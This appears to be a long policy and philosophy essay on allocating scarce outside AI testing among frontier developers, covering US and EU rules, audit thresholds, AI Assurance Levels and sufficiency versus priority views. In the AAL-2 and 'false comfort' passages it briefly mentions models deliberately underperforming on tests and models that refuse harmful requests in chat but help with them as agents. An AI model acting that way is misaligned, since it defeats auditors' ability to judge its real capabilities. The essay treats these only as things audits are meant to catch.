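The federal government has a capability threshold that the public cannot see. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

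A secret threshold is harder to game, because a developer cannot train a model to score just below it. It is also less predictable, although a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres might also increase the supply of testers, if they have spare staff. In the running example, a threshold for cyber ability would probably still miss D, whose danger lies in biology.

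Congress is considering binding requirements for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, ArcaMax reported. As introduced, the bill would have overridden new state requirements on frontier AI audits (MLex, 2026). Transformer reported in December that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. A large developer could then need separate audits for Illinois and the federal government, unless regulators accept the same one.

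Transformer compared the revised bill with two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Both would need far more government evaluators than the United States now has.

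### The European rule and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice. Those that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, as cited in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

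The duty has two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. It must also create no materially different ways of causing harm, and have no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that would likely make it riskier. A developer that releases a cheaper version of an existing model can often meet these conditions.

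This exception frees testers for models that are actually new, which is roughly in line with the harm-averted rule. But the developer makes the comparison, and quick benchmarks can miss a dangerous new ability. Occasional outside checks on models whose developers claim the exception would take little testing capacity compared with testing them all.

The other exception applies when a developer started looking early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. The developer may then proceed without outside testing, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This should make developers more cautious when testers are scarce, but nobody knows how much caution a missing test should add, and the developer that wants to release the model decides how much to add.

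Small and medium-sized companies can ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The office may provide support or resources but does not have to, and the code gives small companies no priority with evaluators. A small signatory could therefore follow every step and still find that every evaluator is busy with larger developers.

### How far the argument for thresholds holds

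Thresholds based on revenue or compute are the most predictable, because a developer can track both figures month by month. However, a small difference in revenue can sharply change a developer's duties. Developer C would need no audit in Illinois with $490 million in revenue but a full one with $510 million, even though its models would be equally dangerous. The change is less abrupt for other duties, because a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still has to publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

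The revenue threshold also takes effect late, because it is based on the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later. By then it may have released several generations of models that no auditor has examined.

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. American companies faced a similar threshold after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audits of internal financial controls, because regulators repeatedly postponed the audits for companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. The economists Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies below the threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable companies, which suggests that some deliberately stayed small.

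AI developers probably have little reason to hold down their revenue, because an audit costs little compared with $500 million. Compute is easier to adjust. A developer planning a training run slightly above 10²⁶ operations could shorten it with almost no loss of capability, or rely more on data from a larger model. The laws also make avoidance easier by requiring audits only of developers above both thresholds, so staying below either one is enough. If exceeding either threshold triggered an audit, developers would have to stay below both to avoid it, but the law would then cover many large companies with harmless models.

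Thresholds are only partly resistant to lobbying. An official who applies a published figure has little discretion to favor particular companies. But companies can still lobby to change the figure or the requirements for those above it, and either change can help a whole group at once. In New York, legislators dropped the audit requirement, narrowed the definition of a large developer and cut the fines, all without exempting any company by name. This kind of lobbying is easier for the public to see because every change appears in the text of the law.

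Legislators have partly anticipated that their thresholds will become outdated. The California law acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. It requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. In Illinois, the first official report with recommended updates is due by January 2029, a year after the audits begin. An agency with the power to adjust the thresholds itself could act faster, but it would become the obvious target for lobbyists.

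The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that enough testers exist. A threshold requires testing for every developer above it but does not supply the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory federal testing before release, which it expects to be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The paper counts roughly five frontier laboratories, already more than METR could staff with teams like the one it has at Anthropic.

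In the running example, suppose a law required three blocks of testing at every developer above the capability line. A, B and C would need nine blocks, but only six exist. If A and C booked their testers first, their audits would avert 49 units of harm, and B, the most dangerous of the three, would get no testing. Giving each developer two blocks would avert 72 units, but none of them would meet the legal requirement. When testers are scarce, a mandate that doesn't specify who is tested first can therefore do worse than the revenue line, which at least leaves testers free to concentrate on A and B.

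Legislators could address a shortage of assessors by training more of them or by requiring fewer developers to be tested. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five laboratories to cover, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, instead favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A market may suit a lower threshold that covers many developers, but for the first few years both approaches would have to recruit from the same few hundred people.

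### Using size to set how often

A threshold can determine how often developers are tested without exempting any of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It must inspect firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and those that audit 100 or fewer at least once every three years. It can also carry out special inspections at any time. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors, but the same schedule could apply to AI developers.

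The number of clients is a rough measure of how many investors a firm's mistakes would hurt, but a poor measure of how likely those mistakes are. In recent years the board's inspectors have found serious faults in a larger share of the audits they examined at small firms than at the four largest. If the board had inspected only firms above a certain size, it would have missed many of these faults.

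Suppose the allocator in the running example gave two blocks each year to A and B, and two to one of the smaller developers, rotating among C, D and E. Suppose also that new models restored the preventable harm every year. Testing would avert 72 units of harm in C's year, 58.5 in D's and 49.5 in E's. The average of 60 a year is slightly more than the 56 averted under the revenue line, and no developer could expect to avoid testing permanently. It is well below the 72 averted under the capability line, mainly because C would go untested two years out of three.

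Three years is also long enough for a developer in D's position to train, release and replace a dangerous model between two scheduled visits. Size could still set the minimum frequency of visits if a change in the model, such as a new ability in biology, also triggered a special inspection. The PCAOB has the power to conduct special inspections of audit firms. The allocator would have to keep some testers free for these visits, which is difficult when every developer above the threshold already has a legal claim on their time.

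## Sufficiency standards

Under a sufficiency standard, the allocator brings every developer up to a set amount of outside testing before any developer gets more. This would set a minimum amount of testing, which the Illinois audit law lacks.

### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters about money is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes Frankfurt's test that people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more money than they have. They may still like to have more, but if their lives go badly, a lack of money is not the reason.

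Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. In "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), Paula Casal divided it into two claims. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain line, free from deprivation. The negative claim is that no further requirements, such as equality, apply above that line. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

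*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) quotes Casal's argument against the negative claim. In her example, a hospital already gives every patient adequate care. A donor then provides luxuries such as delicious meals and spare rooms for visitors, and the administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. This seems unfair, although every patient has enough. *Why not More Equality?* explains that egalitarians are puzzled that sufficientarians tolerate inequalities that no choice or effort justifies. An allocator who accepted the negative claim could likewise send all its spare testers to a favourite developer once every developer had reached the sufficiency threshold.

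*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* notes that the negative claim applies only once everyone has crossed the sufficiency threshold. When there are too few testers to bring every developer to that threshold, allocation depends mainly on the positive claim.

In 2003, Roger Crisp proposed a sufficiency standard based on compassion. Crisp imagined an impartial and compassionate observer, who would feel special concern for people who are badly off but not for rich people merely because others are richer. The threshold is the point at which this concern ends. Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold take absolute priority over benefits to people above it, and count for more the worse off the recipients are. Among people above the threshold, nobody has special priority, and the allocator may do the most good in total.

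Shields replaced the negative claim with a weaker one, that our reasons for benefiting people change, though not necessarily completely, once they have enough. This suits outside testing, because only some of the reasons for testing a model run out. Once competent outsiders have examined a model, there is no longer a reason to get a first independent look at it. Another test might still find more faults, and the allocator can compare that reason to continue with the same reason for testing other models.

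### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what "enough" might mean in AI, defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At the higher levels they check more themselves, and at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
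|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Outside connection to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take more skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, safety records, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
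| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, plus inspection of computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

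At AAL-1, a small team runs its own private tests, does some limited red-teaming, and switches the safety filters on and off to see what they block. After three weeks of testing, it might conclude that it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled team with more time might have found such evidence. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, though they acknowledge that some other fields would not consider such a limited review an audit.

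At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, investigate whether the model deliberately underperforms, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They also read records of release decisions and ask staff how the company makes them in practice. They still assume that their sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

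Under AAL-3, auditors can examine the whole company, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and several audit teams working independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

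They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but the figures give a rough idea of how much tester time each level would take. At METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 a year, $300,000 pays for about 31 tester-weeks and $600,000 for about 62. The true numbers would be lower if much of the money was spent on computing, and higher if the testers earned less. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, about 104 tester-weeks, would cost roughly $1 million in salaries at the same rate, which is close to the estimate for AAL-2. Even the cheapest AAL-1 would probably take more than the 24 tester-weeks in the running example, so a block in that example represents a much less thorough test.

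Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as a leader if, in the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. Neither recommendation covers systems outside the frontier, so a small company with a specialised biology tool, like D, might have no minimum to meet.

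### What could fix the line

Brundage and colleagues do not try to settle which level each kind of company needs, and governments have not settled it either. In September 2026 California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter that month in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Such standards could require enough testing to expose serious dangers, enough to let the public trust a release, or as much as the available testers can manage.

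The first basis is the most closely connected with the purpose of testing. It resembles one of the clearest thresholds in philosophy. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer, 2021) gives the example that if the aim is for people to be well nourished, they have enough food once they are. Testers can sometimes identify a similar point. If a model might help with a known list of dangerous laboratory procedures, they have done enough in that respect once they have competently tested it on every procedure on the list.

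There is seldom such a point for unknown dangers. Suppose that each block of testing has an even chance of exposing a serious danger that earlier blocks missed. One block would miss it half the time, two blocks a quarter of the time and three an eighth. None of these is a natural stopping point, so someone has to choose an acceptable chance of missing the danger. A 90 per cent chance of finding it would take four blocks, and an allocator with six blocks could meet that standard at only one developer.

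The amount of testing needed to expose a danger also grows as safeguards improve and companies rely more on AI agents. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and whether the models behave as intended. AAL-1 would barely cover the first two. If Charnock and colleagues are right, a level that was adequate for a chatbot in 2024 is too low for a company that lets agents do much of its work.

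A standard based on trust sets a different threshold for each decision. A business that wants a model to draft emails may reasonably rely on AAL-1, while Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. Because people can also trust a release too readily, or distrust it whatever the testers find, the standard should be the evidence a reasonable person would want before making a particular decision. Trust is therefore a useful basis for assurance levels, which are meant to show how far others can rely on an audit. It is less useful for setting a single minimum, unless the allocator first decides whose reliance matters most.

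A standard based on available capacity is the easiest to calculate, because it is the number of tester-weeks divided by the number of developers, but it doesn't measure danger. Under this standard, six blocks would be enough for five developers this year and for ten next year. Feasibility clearly influenced the choice of AAL-1 as a floor, since AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet possible. Feasibility is a sound reason to start at AAL-1, provided that nobody treats that starting point as proof of safety.

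### A floor for five developers

In the running example, a floor of one block per developer uses five of the six blocks and averts 56 units of harm. Under the negative claim, the allocator could send the sixth block anywhere, since every developer would already have enough. That block would avert half a unit of harm at E and 10 units at B. Following Crisp, the allocator can switch to averting the most harm once every developer has reached the floor, and so choose B.

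| Division | Blocks for A, B, C, D, E | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Most harm averted | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 73 |
| One block each, sixth to B | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 66 |
| One block each, sixth to E | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 56.5 |
| Two blocks each for A, B and C | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 72 |
| Two blocks each for A, D and E | 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 30 |

With the sixth block at B, the total is 66, which is 7 less than the best possible 73. The whole difference comes from covering E, because its first block averts 1 unit, whereas a second block at C would have averted 8.

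This is a large loss for the sake of testing an ordinary chatbot, but the figures assume that the allocator knows E is nearly harmless. Suppose E actually had 140 units of preventable harm. An allocator that skipped E would still avert 73 units and never learn of its mistake. With a floor, E's first block would avert 70 units and reveal the danger. If the allocator had held back the sixth block until the first results arrived, it could send that block to E too, and avert 160 units in total.

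On these numbers, the floor averts more harm on average if the chance that E is this dangerous is above 7 per cent. An allocator that knew the chance was that high would have a reason to test E under the harm-averted rule anyway. The floor is valuable when the allocator has underestimated the chance, which is most likely with a developer that no outsider has examined.

This argument supports a low floor better than a high one, because the initial evaluation reveals the most. It also justifies the floor as a way to protect people rather than as something developers are owed, which fits the earlier finding that the people exposed to a model have a stronger claim than its developer. Timmer attributes to Larry Temkin the objection that sufficientarians ignore whether people are to blame for being badly off. Protecting users answers this objection, because B's users are not at fault for its weak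 in-house testing, even if B is.

### Counting heads or reducing shortfalls

Suppose the minimum is two blocks per developer. The five developers would need ten, but there are only enough blocks for three of them to reach the minimum. Kuppler and colleagues write the sufficiency principle as a rule that a public agency should give a client the resource if and only if the client would otherwise fall below the minimum. All five developers meet that condition, and the rule does not rank them.

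Frankfurt proposed distributing resources so that as many people as possible have enough, which philosophers call a headcount principle. It equally favours all ten ways of bringing three of the five developers up to the sufficiency threshold. Testing A, B and C averts 72 units of harm, while testing A, D and E averts 30, but an allocator that only counted how many developers reached the threshold would have no reason to prefer the first group.

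The usual alternative is to reduce how far people fall below the line. But if the allocator measures these shortfalls in blocks, the same difficulty arises. The five developers are each two blocks short, so any distribution of six blocks leaves a total shortfall of four, as long as nobody receives more than two. The allocator could cover three developers fully or give all five at least one block. Giving larger shortfalls extra weight would favour the second option, but would not settle who gets the sixth block.

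Maximizing the number who reach the line can also direct help to the wrong place. Shields gives the example of a line at 100 units, where one person has 99 and another has 1. A strict headcount principle requires giving the first person 1 unit instead of giving the second 98. In the running example, suppose that the line is two blocks, E has already had one, B has had none and a single block remains. The same principle would give the block to E because only E can reach the line, even though the block would avert half a unit of harm at E and 20 units at B.

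Timmer defends a weaker form of headcounting, in which someone's reaching the line is a reason in favour of a distribution, but other reasons can outweigh it. If one remaining block could either finish the work at A, averting 6 units, or start it at D, averting 7, the value of a completed test might justify choosing A. It could hardly justify choosing E over B, where the difference is 19.5 units.

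Timmer thinks that anyone who values people having enough for its own sake should give headcounting some weight. If reaching the line is only a means to something else, whether headcounting matters depends on the aim. In Timmer's examples, headcounting suits an army that needs to save as many lives as possible to win a war, but a government that wants to reduce crime may do better by moving everyone closer to the line than by getting as many people as possible across it.

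A testing floor is also a means to an end, so maximizing the number of developers that reach it makes sense only where an incomplete test achieves little. This may be true of a legally required audit, because a company that completes only half of one has not complied. It is much less true of red-teaming, because each serious fault that testers find in the first week is worth fixing even if they never return.

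Setting the line by the harm that remains, rather than by the blocks received, avoids much of this trouble. Suppose a developer has had enough testing once its remaining preventable harm is at most 12 units. E meets this standard without any testing, A and D need one block each, and B and C need two each. This uses exactly six blocks and averts 73 units, as much as the best division does. The match is partly luck, because with a line of 10 units A would need a second block, bringing the total to seven.

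With six blocks and a line of 10 units of remaining harm, at most four of the five developers can reach the line. An allocator that only maximised the number reaching it could avert anywhere from 50 to 73 units. One that minimised the total excess above the line would avert 73 and leave only A above it, by 2 units. A standard based on remaining harm therefore works better in both respects, but it requires the estimates that a fixed number of blocks was meant to avoid. It also doesn't account for how the harm is distributed among people. A's remaining 12 units could be a slight risk to millions of users or a serious one to a few thousand.

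### The arbitrariness of the line

Critics of sufficientarianism doubt that any particular threshold should make so much difference to priority. Casal found it strange that people could "plummet" from absolute priority to none, and Richard Arneson argued that a small change in someone's situation should not produce a large change in what others ought to do for them. If testing were allocated this way, a developer just short of its second block would come before every developer above the threshold, then lose all priority after one more afternoon of work.

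Timmer replies that John Rawls's egalitarian theory has similar jumps, because it gives basic liberties absolute priority over economic resources. Sufficientarians are therefore not alone in facing this problem, but that does not make an abrupt line easier to defend. Shields's version is more helpful because it would let an allocator give extra weight to testing below the line without giving it absolute priority. In the running example, E's first block would come before C's second only if the allocator multiplied the benefit of E's block by more than eight.

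Timmer also points out that people can often recognise who is below a line without agreeing exactly where it is. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many survivors lacked food and shelter. A developer that releases a powerful model without any outside testing is below every plausible line. The allocator can start with such developers while people still disagree about whether three or five weeks of testing would be enough.

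The assurance levels are also less arbitrary than a number of weeks. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 means gathering independent evidence instead of trusting the company's statements, a difference in kind that customers and regulators have good reason to care about. The exact duration of each level is still a matter of judgement, but that need not stop people from accepting the levels as a standard.

### False comfort from a thin test

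A floor can do harm if people mistake it for a guarantee of safety. Suppose D receives its single block, and its preventable harm falls from 14 units to 7. Laboratories that had been wary of D's biology tool now adopt it because outsiders have examined it. If twice as many people use the tool and the remaining harm doubles as a result, D is back at the 14 units it had before the test.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's safest product while a riskier version is available to selected customers. The company may later connect the tested model to new tools or relax a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a simple conversation may help with them when working through a long task as an agent. An AAL-1 audit is especially prone to these problems because it focuses on one system for a short time.

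Commercial pressure could make the reassurance from audits even less reliable. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the proposed market in AI verification with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency withheld the top grade, they could go to another. As a result, many risky packages received the highest rating. Scholl concludes that competing auditors will favour speed and low cost over safety. The comparison is strongest where the developer chooses the auditor and the auditor awards a simple grade, and weaker for a nonprofit like METR, which takes no fees and publishes its reasoning.

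A sufficiency standard adds to this pressure, because a developer that only has to meet a minimum will look for the easiest way to meet it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public. If the standard counted only weeks of testing, a developer could meet it by running easy tests for the required time.

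The allocator can reduce the danger by controlling what developers may claim. An AAL-1 report could list which systems the auditors examined, what they took on trust and which risks they would probably have missed. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. These measures would help regulators and large customers, who read reports. Ordinary users may learn only that a model "passed", so an allocator that sets a low floor should probably forbid developers from advertising a pass as a safety certificate.

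### A floor that sinks

If capacity determines the floor, each new developer lowers it. Six blocks are enough to give five developers one each, but twelve developers would get only half a block each, or two tester-weeks. The developers already in the queue would receive less scrutiny even though their models had become no safer.

The floor can also fall while the number of tester-weeks stays the same, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the widening gap between what systems can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, proposes public, standardised testing tools to close the gap. These tools could slow the floor's fall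 by making a basic test much cheaper, but they would mostly find the dangers that their designers expected.

It is better to set the minimum amount of testing according to the danger and report openly how many developers fall short of it. If revealing a serious problem takes at least one block of testing, and twelve developers share six blocks, half of them will go untested. The allocator then has to admit that six developers lack adequate testing, which is a stronger argument for training more testers, or for delaying some releases, than a table showing twelve very thin tests. The allocator also needs some other way to choose which six developers to test, because the sufficiency standard does not provide one.

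A fixed floor with absolute priority has the opposite weakness, because hard cases can use up all the testing capacity. Suppose a sixth developer had an unusual model that needed six blocks to determine whether it was dangerous. Bringing that developer up to the floor would use all the capacity, even if those blocks averted only 5 units of harm. An allocator could prevent this by capping the work done to bring any one developer up to the floor, or by letting a large enough benefit elsewhere take priority over the floor.

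## Priority-weighted standards

A priority-weighted standard counts all the harm that testing averts, but gives more weight to harm averted for people who are worse off. This extra weight does not suddenly end at any threshold. If a block of testing could avert either 10 units of harm for well-off people or 8 for badly off people, the allocator may choose the 8 without holding that the badly off must always come first.

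### The Priority View

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this idea prominent in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, which begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit gives the first and second child well-being levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, yet Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the second child. One way to defend this judgement is what Parfit calls the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

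Parfit's numbers measure benefits, not resources. A fraud that costs each victim £100 usually hurts a poor victim more than a rich one, and a good estimate of harm already includes that difference. Under the Priority View, even when two people would lose the same amount of well-being, sparing the worse-off person matters more.

Parfit left the idea in words. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has since done much to work it out mathematically, and sets out the modern form with Nils Holtug in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). If w₁ is the lifetime well-being of the first person, w₂ that of the second, and so on up to the last person, N, the best outcome is the one with the highest value of

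g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N).

A utilitarian adds up the levels of well-being. A prioritarian applies the function g to each level before adding. This function is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that its graph keeps rising but becomes less steep. If g is the square root, raising someone from 9 to 10 adds about 0.162 to the total, while raising someone from 99 to 100 adds about 0.050. The same one-unit benefit therefore counts a little over three times as much for the worse-off person.

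Under the square root function, the suburb still scores higher for Nagel's family, at 8 against about 7.63 for the city. Under −1/w, which flattens faster, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 against −0.151. Both functions are prioritarian, and Parfit thought that only judgement could settle how much extra weight the worse off should get.

Adler's argument for giving the worse off some extra weight starts from people's claims. Suppose a change would take a little well-being from Iris and give the same amount to Juan, who is worse off, narrowing the gap between them. Iris has a claim against the change and Juan has a claim for it. Since the amount at stake is the same for both, it doesn't make either claim stronger. If a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all, Juan's claim is stronger. A utilitarian can reject this argument only by denying that the level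 matters, which is hard to accept when one person is destitute and the other is comfortable.

### How priority differs from its rivals

Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, often want to help the worst off too, but for a different reason. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that, on their view, it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, because the inequality between the sighted and the blind would disappear. Prioritarians avoid this objection because they care how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. An egalitarian allocator would have some reason to cancel a test at A merely so that A's users were no safer than B's, while a prioritarian allocator would have none.

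A sufficiency standard like Roger Crisp's gives people below a threshold absolute priority over people above it. Under the Priority View, a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small one to worse-off people, regardless of any threshold.

The most extreme alternative, absolute priority, always puts the worst-off person first. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates it with Darsh, who has the same serious chronic illness as a group of other patients and also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under absolute priority, Darsh gets the pill, however many others it could cure. In the running example, an allocator that gave absolute priority to the poorest developer might send all six blocks to E, the ordinary chatbot company, which would avert just under 2 units of harm.

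Research on algorithmic allocation has reached a similar conclusion about groups. The wasteful fairness requirements that Bachmat and Livni Navon identified include maximising the benefit of the group that gains least. They also prove that the loss of total benefit is limited under their version of "proportional fairness", a rule that originally maximises the product of everyone's benefits. Maximising this product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the benefits' logarithms. Because the logarithm is a concave function, proportional fairness is close to the prioritarian formula, with groups in place of people and benefits in place of levels of well-being.

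Priority for the badly off is not absolute. Kuppler and colleagues note that small benefits to many well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to one badly off person. Under square-root weighting, raising one person from 0 to 25 is worth as much as raising about 100 people from 100 to 101, compared with 25 people without weights. A developer with hundreds of millions of users easily exceeds either number. Anyone who wants to protect a few people from terrible harm, whatever the benefit to the many, therefore needs a further rule.

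### Weighting people who face a risk

Testing mostly changes people's risks, so the allocator also has to decide whether to judge how badly off people are before or after those risks play out. "Ex ante" prioritarians apply the concave function to each person's expected well-being, while "ex post" prioritarians apply it to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, then take the probability-weighted average.

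The choice between ex ante and ex post priority can reverse the allocation. Suppose one test would spare a person at level 25 a sure loss of 1 unit. Another would remove a one-in-80 chance that a person at level 80 falls to zero, which is also an expected loss of 1 unit. With the square root, the first test is worth about 0.10 on either view. The second is worth about 0.06 ex ante, because the person has good prospects, but about 0.11 ex post, because the catastrophe would leave them with nothing. Ex ante priority favours testing for everyday harms to poor people, while ex post priority gives more weight to disasters, regardless of how well off the victims were beforehand.

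Both views have awkward results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the choice is between giving Carlie and Dave 50 each and tossing a coin to decide who gets 80 and who gets 20. Ex ante prioritarians are indifferent, since each person expects 50 either way, but once the coin had landed they would rank the equal split above the unequal one. Ex post prioritarians prefer the equal split, and would still prefer it if each person got slightly less than 50, even though both would then have better prospects with the coin toss.

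Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to the Priority View with a case in which only one person's well-being is at stake. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, restates such a case with numbers. Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or level 80, and nobody can ask what he would prefer. One act would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and the other would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The second has the larger expected benefit, 5.5 units against 5, but prioritarians choose the first.

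Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores the unity of a person's life. A possible gain to Tom can make up for a possible loss to him, but a gain to someone else can't. They accept priority for the worse off when different people have competing claims. *Reply to Crisp*, their answer to a critic, adds that while nobody knows who will be badly off, we can justify to each person maximising their expected benefit, but we can't justify this to someone who already knows they will be badly off.

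Parfit replies by adding a second person, Ted. One of the two is at 10 and the other at 80, and nobody knows who is at which level. Tom's prospects are the same as before, and Otsuka agrees that here we should help whoever is at 10. Parfit cannot see why Tom, if he is badly off, would have a good complaint about the other choice when Ted is present but not when Ted is absent.

Even if Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, their objection affects few decisions about outside testing. It could matter when testers choose which of two faults to look for in a single model whose users all face the same prospects. When an allocator already knows that one developer's users are much worse off than another's, the two groups' interests conflict, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also give some priority to the worse off.

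### Badly off people and poor developers

Parfit's argument supports giving extra weight to worse-off people whom a model puts at risk, but not to poorly resourced developers, because a company has no well-being of its own. Extra weight for those developers needs a separate justification, such as fair competition or the difficulty of paying for tests.

These two kinds of weight can conflict. Suppose B, a rich company, runs a free chatbot that mostly advises poor people on debt and illness, while harm from the other companies' models falls on people of average means. An allocator concerned with the people harmed might give harm from B's chatbot a weight of 2 and other harm a weight of 1. One concerned with developers' resources might give the large companies, A and B, a weight of 1, mid-sized C a weight of 1.5, and the small companies, D and E, a weight of 3. Each allocator multiplies the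 harm that a block would avert at each company by the weight, then assigns blocks one at a time to the company with the highest result.

| What the weights reflect | Weights for A, B, C, D, E | Blocks for A, B, C, D, E | Harm averted (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 73 |
| How badly off the people exposed are | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 71 |
| How few resources the developer has | 1, 1, 1.5, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 0 | 66.5 |

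With weights for people, the only block held by D, the small biology company, goes to B. Weights for developers instead move one block from B to D. The fixed weights simplify the prioritarian formula, in which the weight on a person's benefits falls as that person becomes better off.

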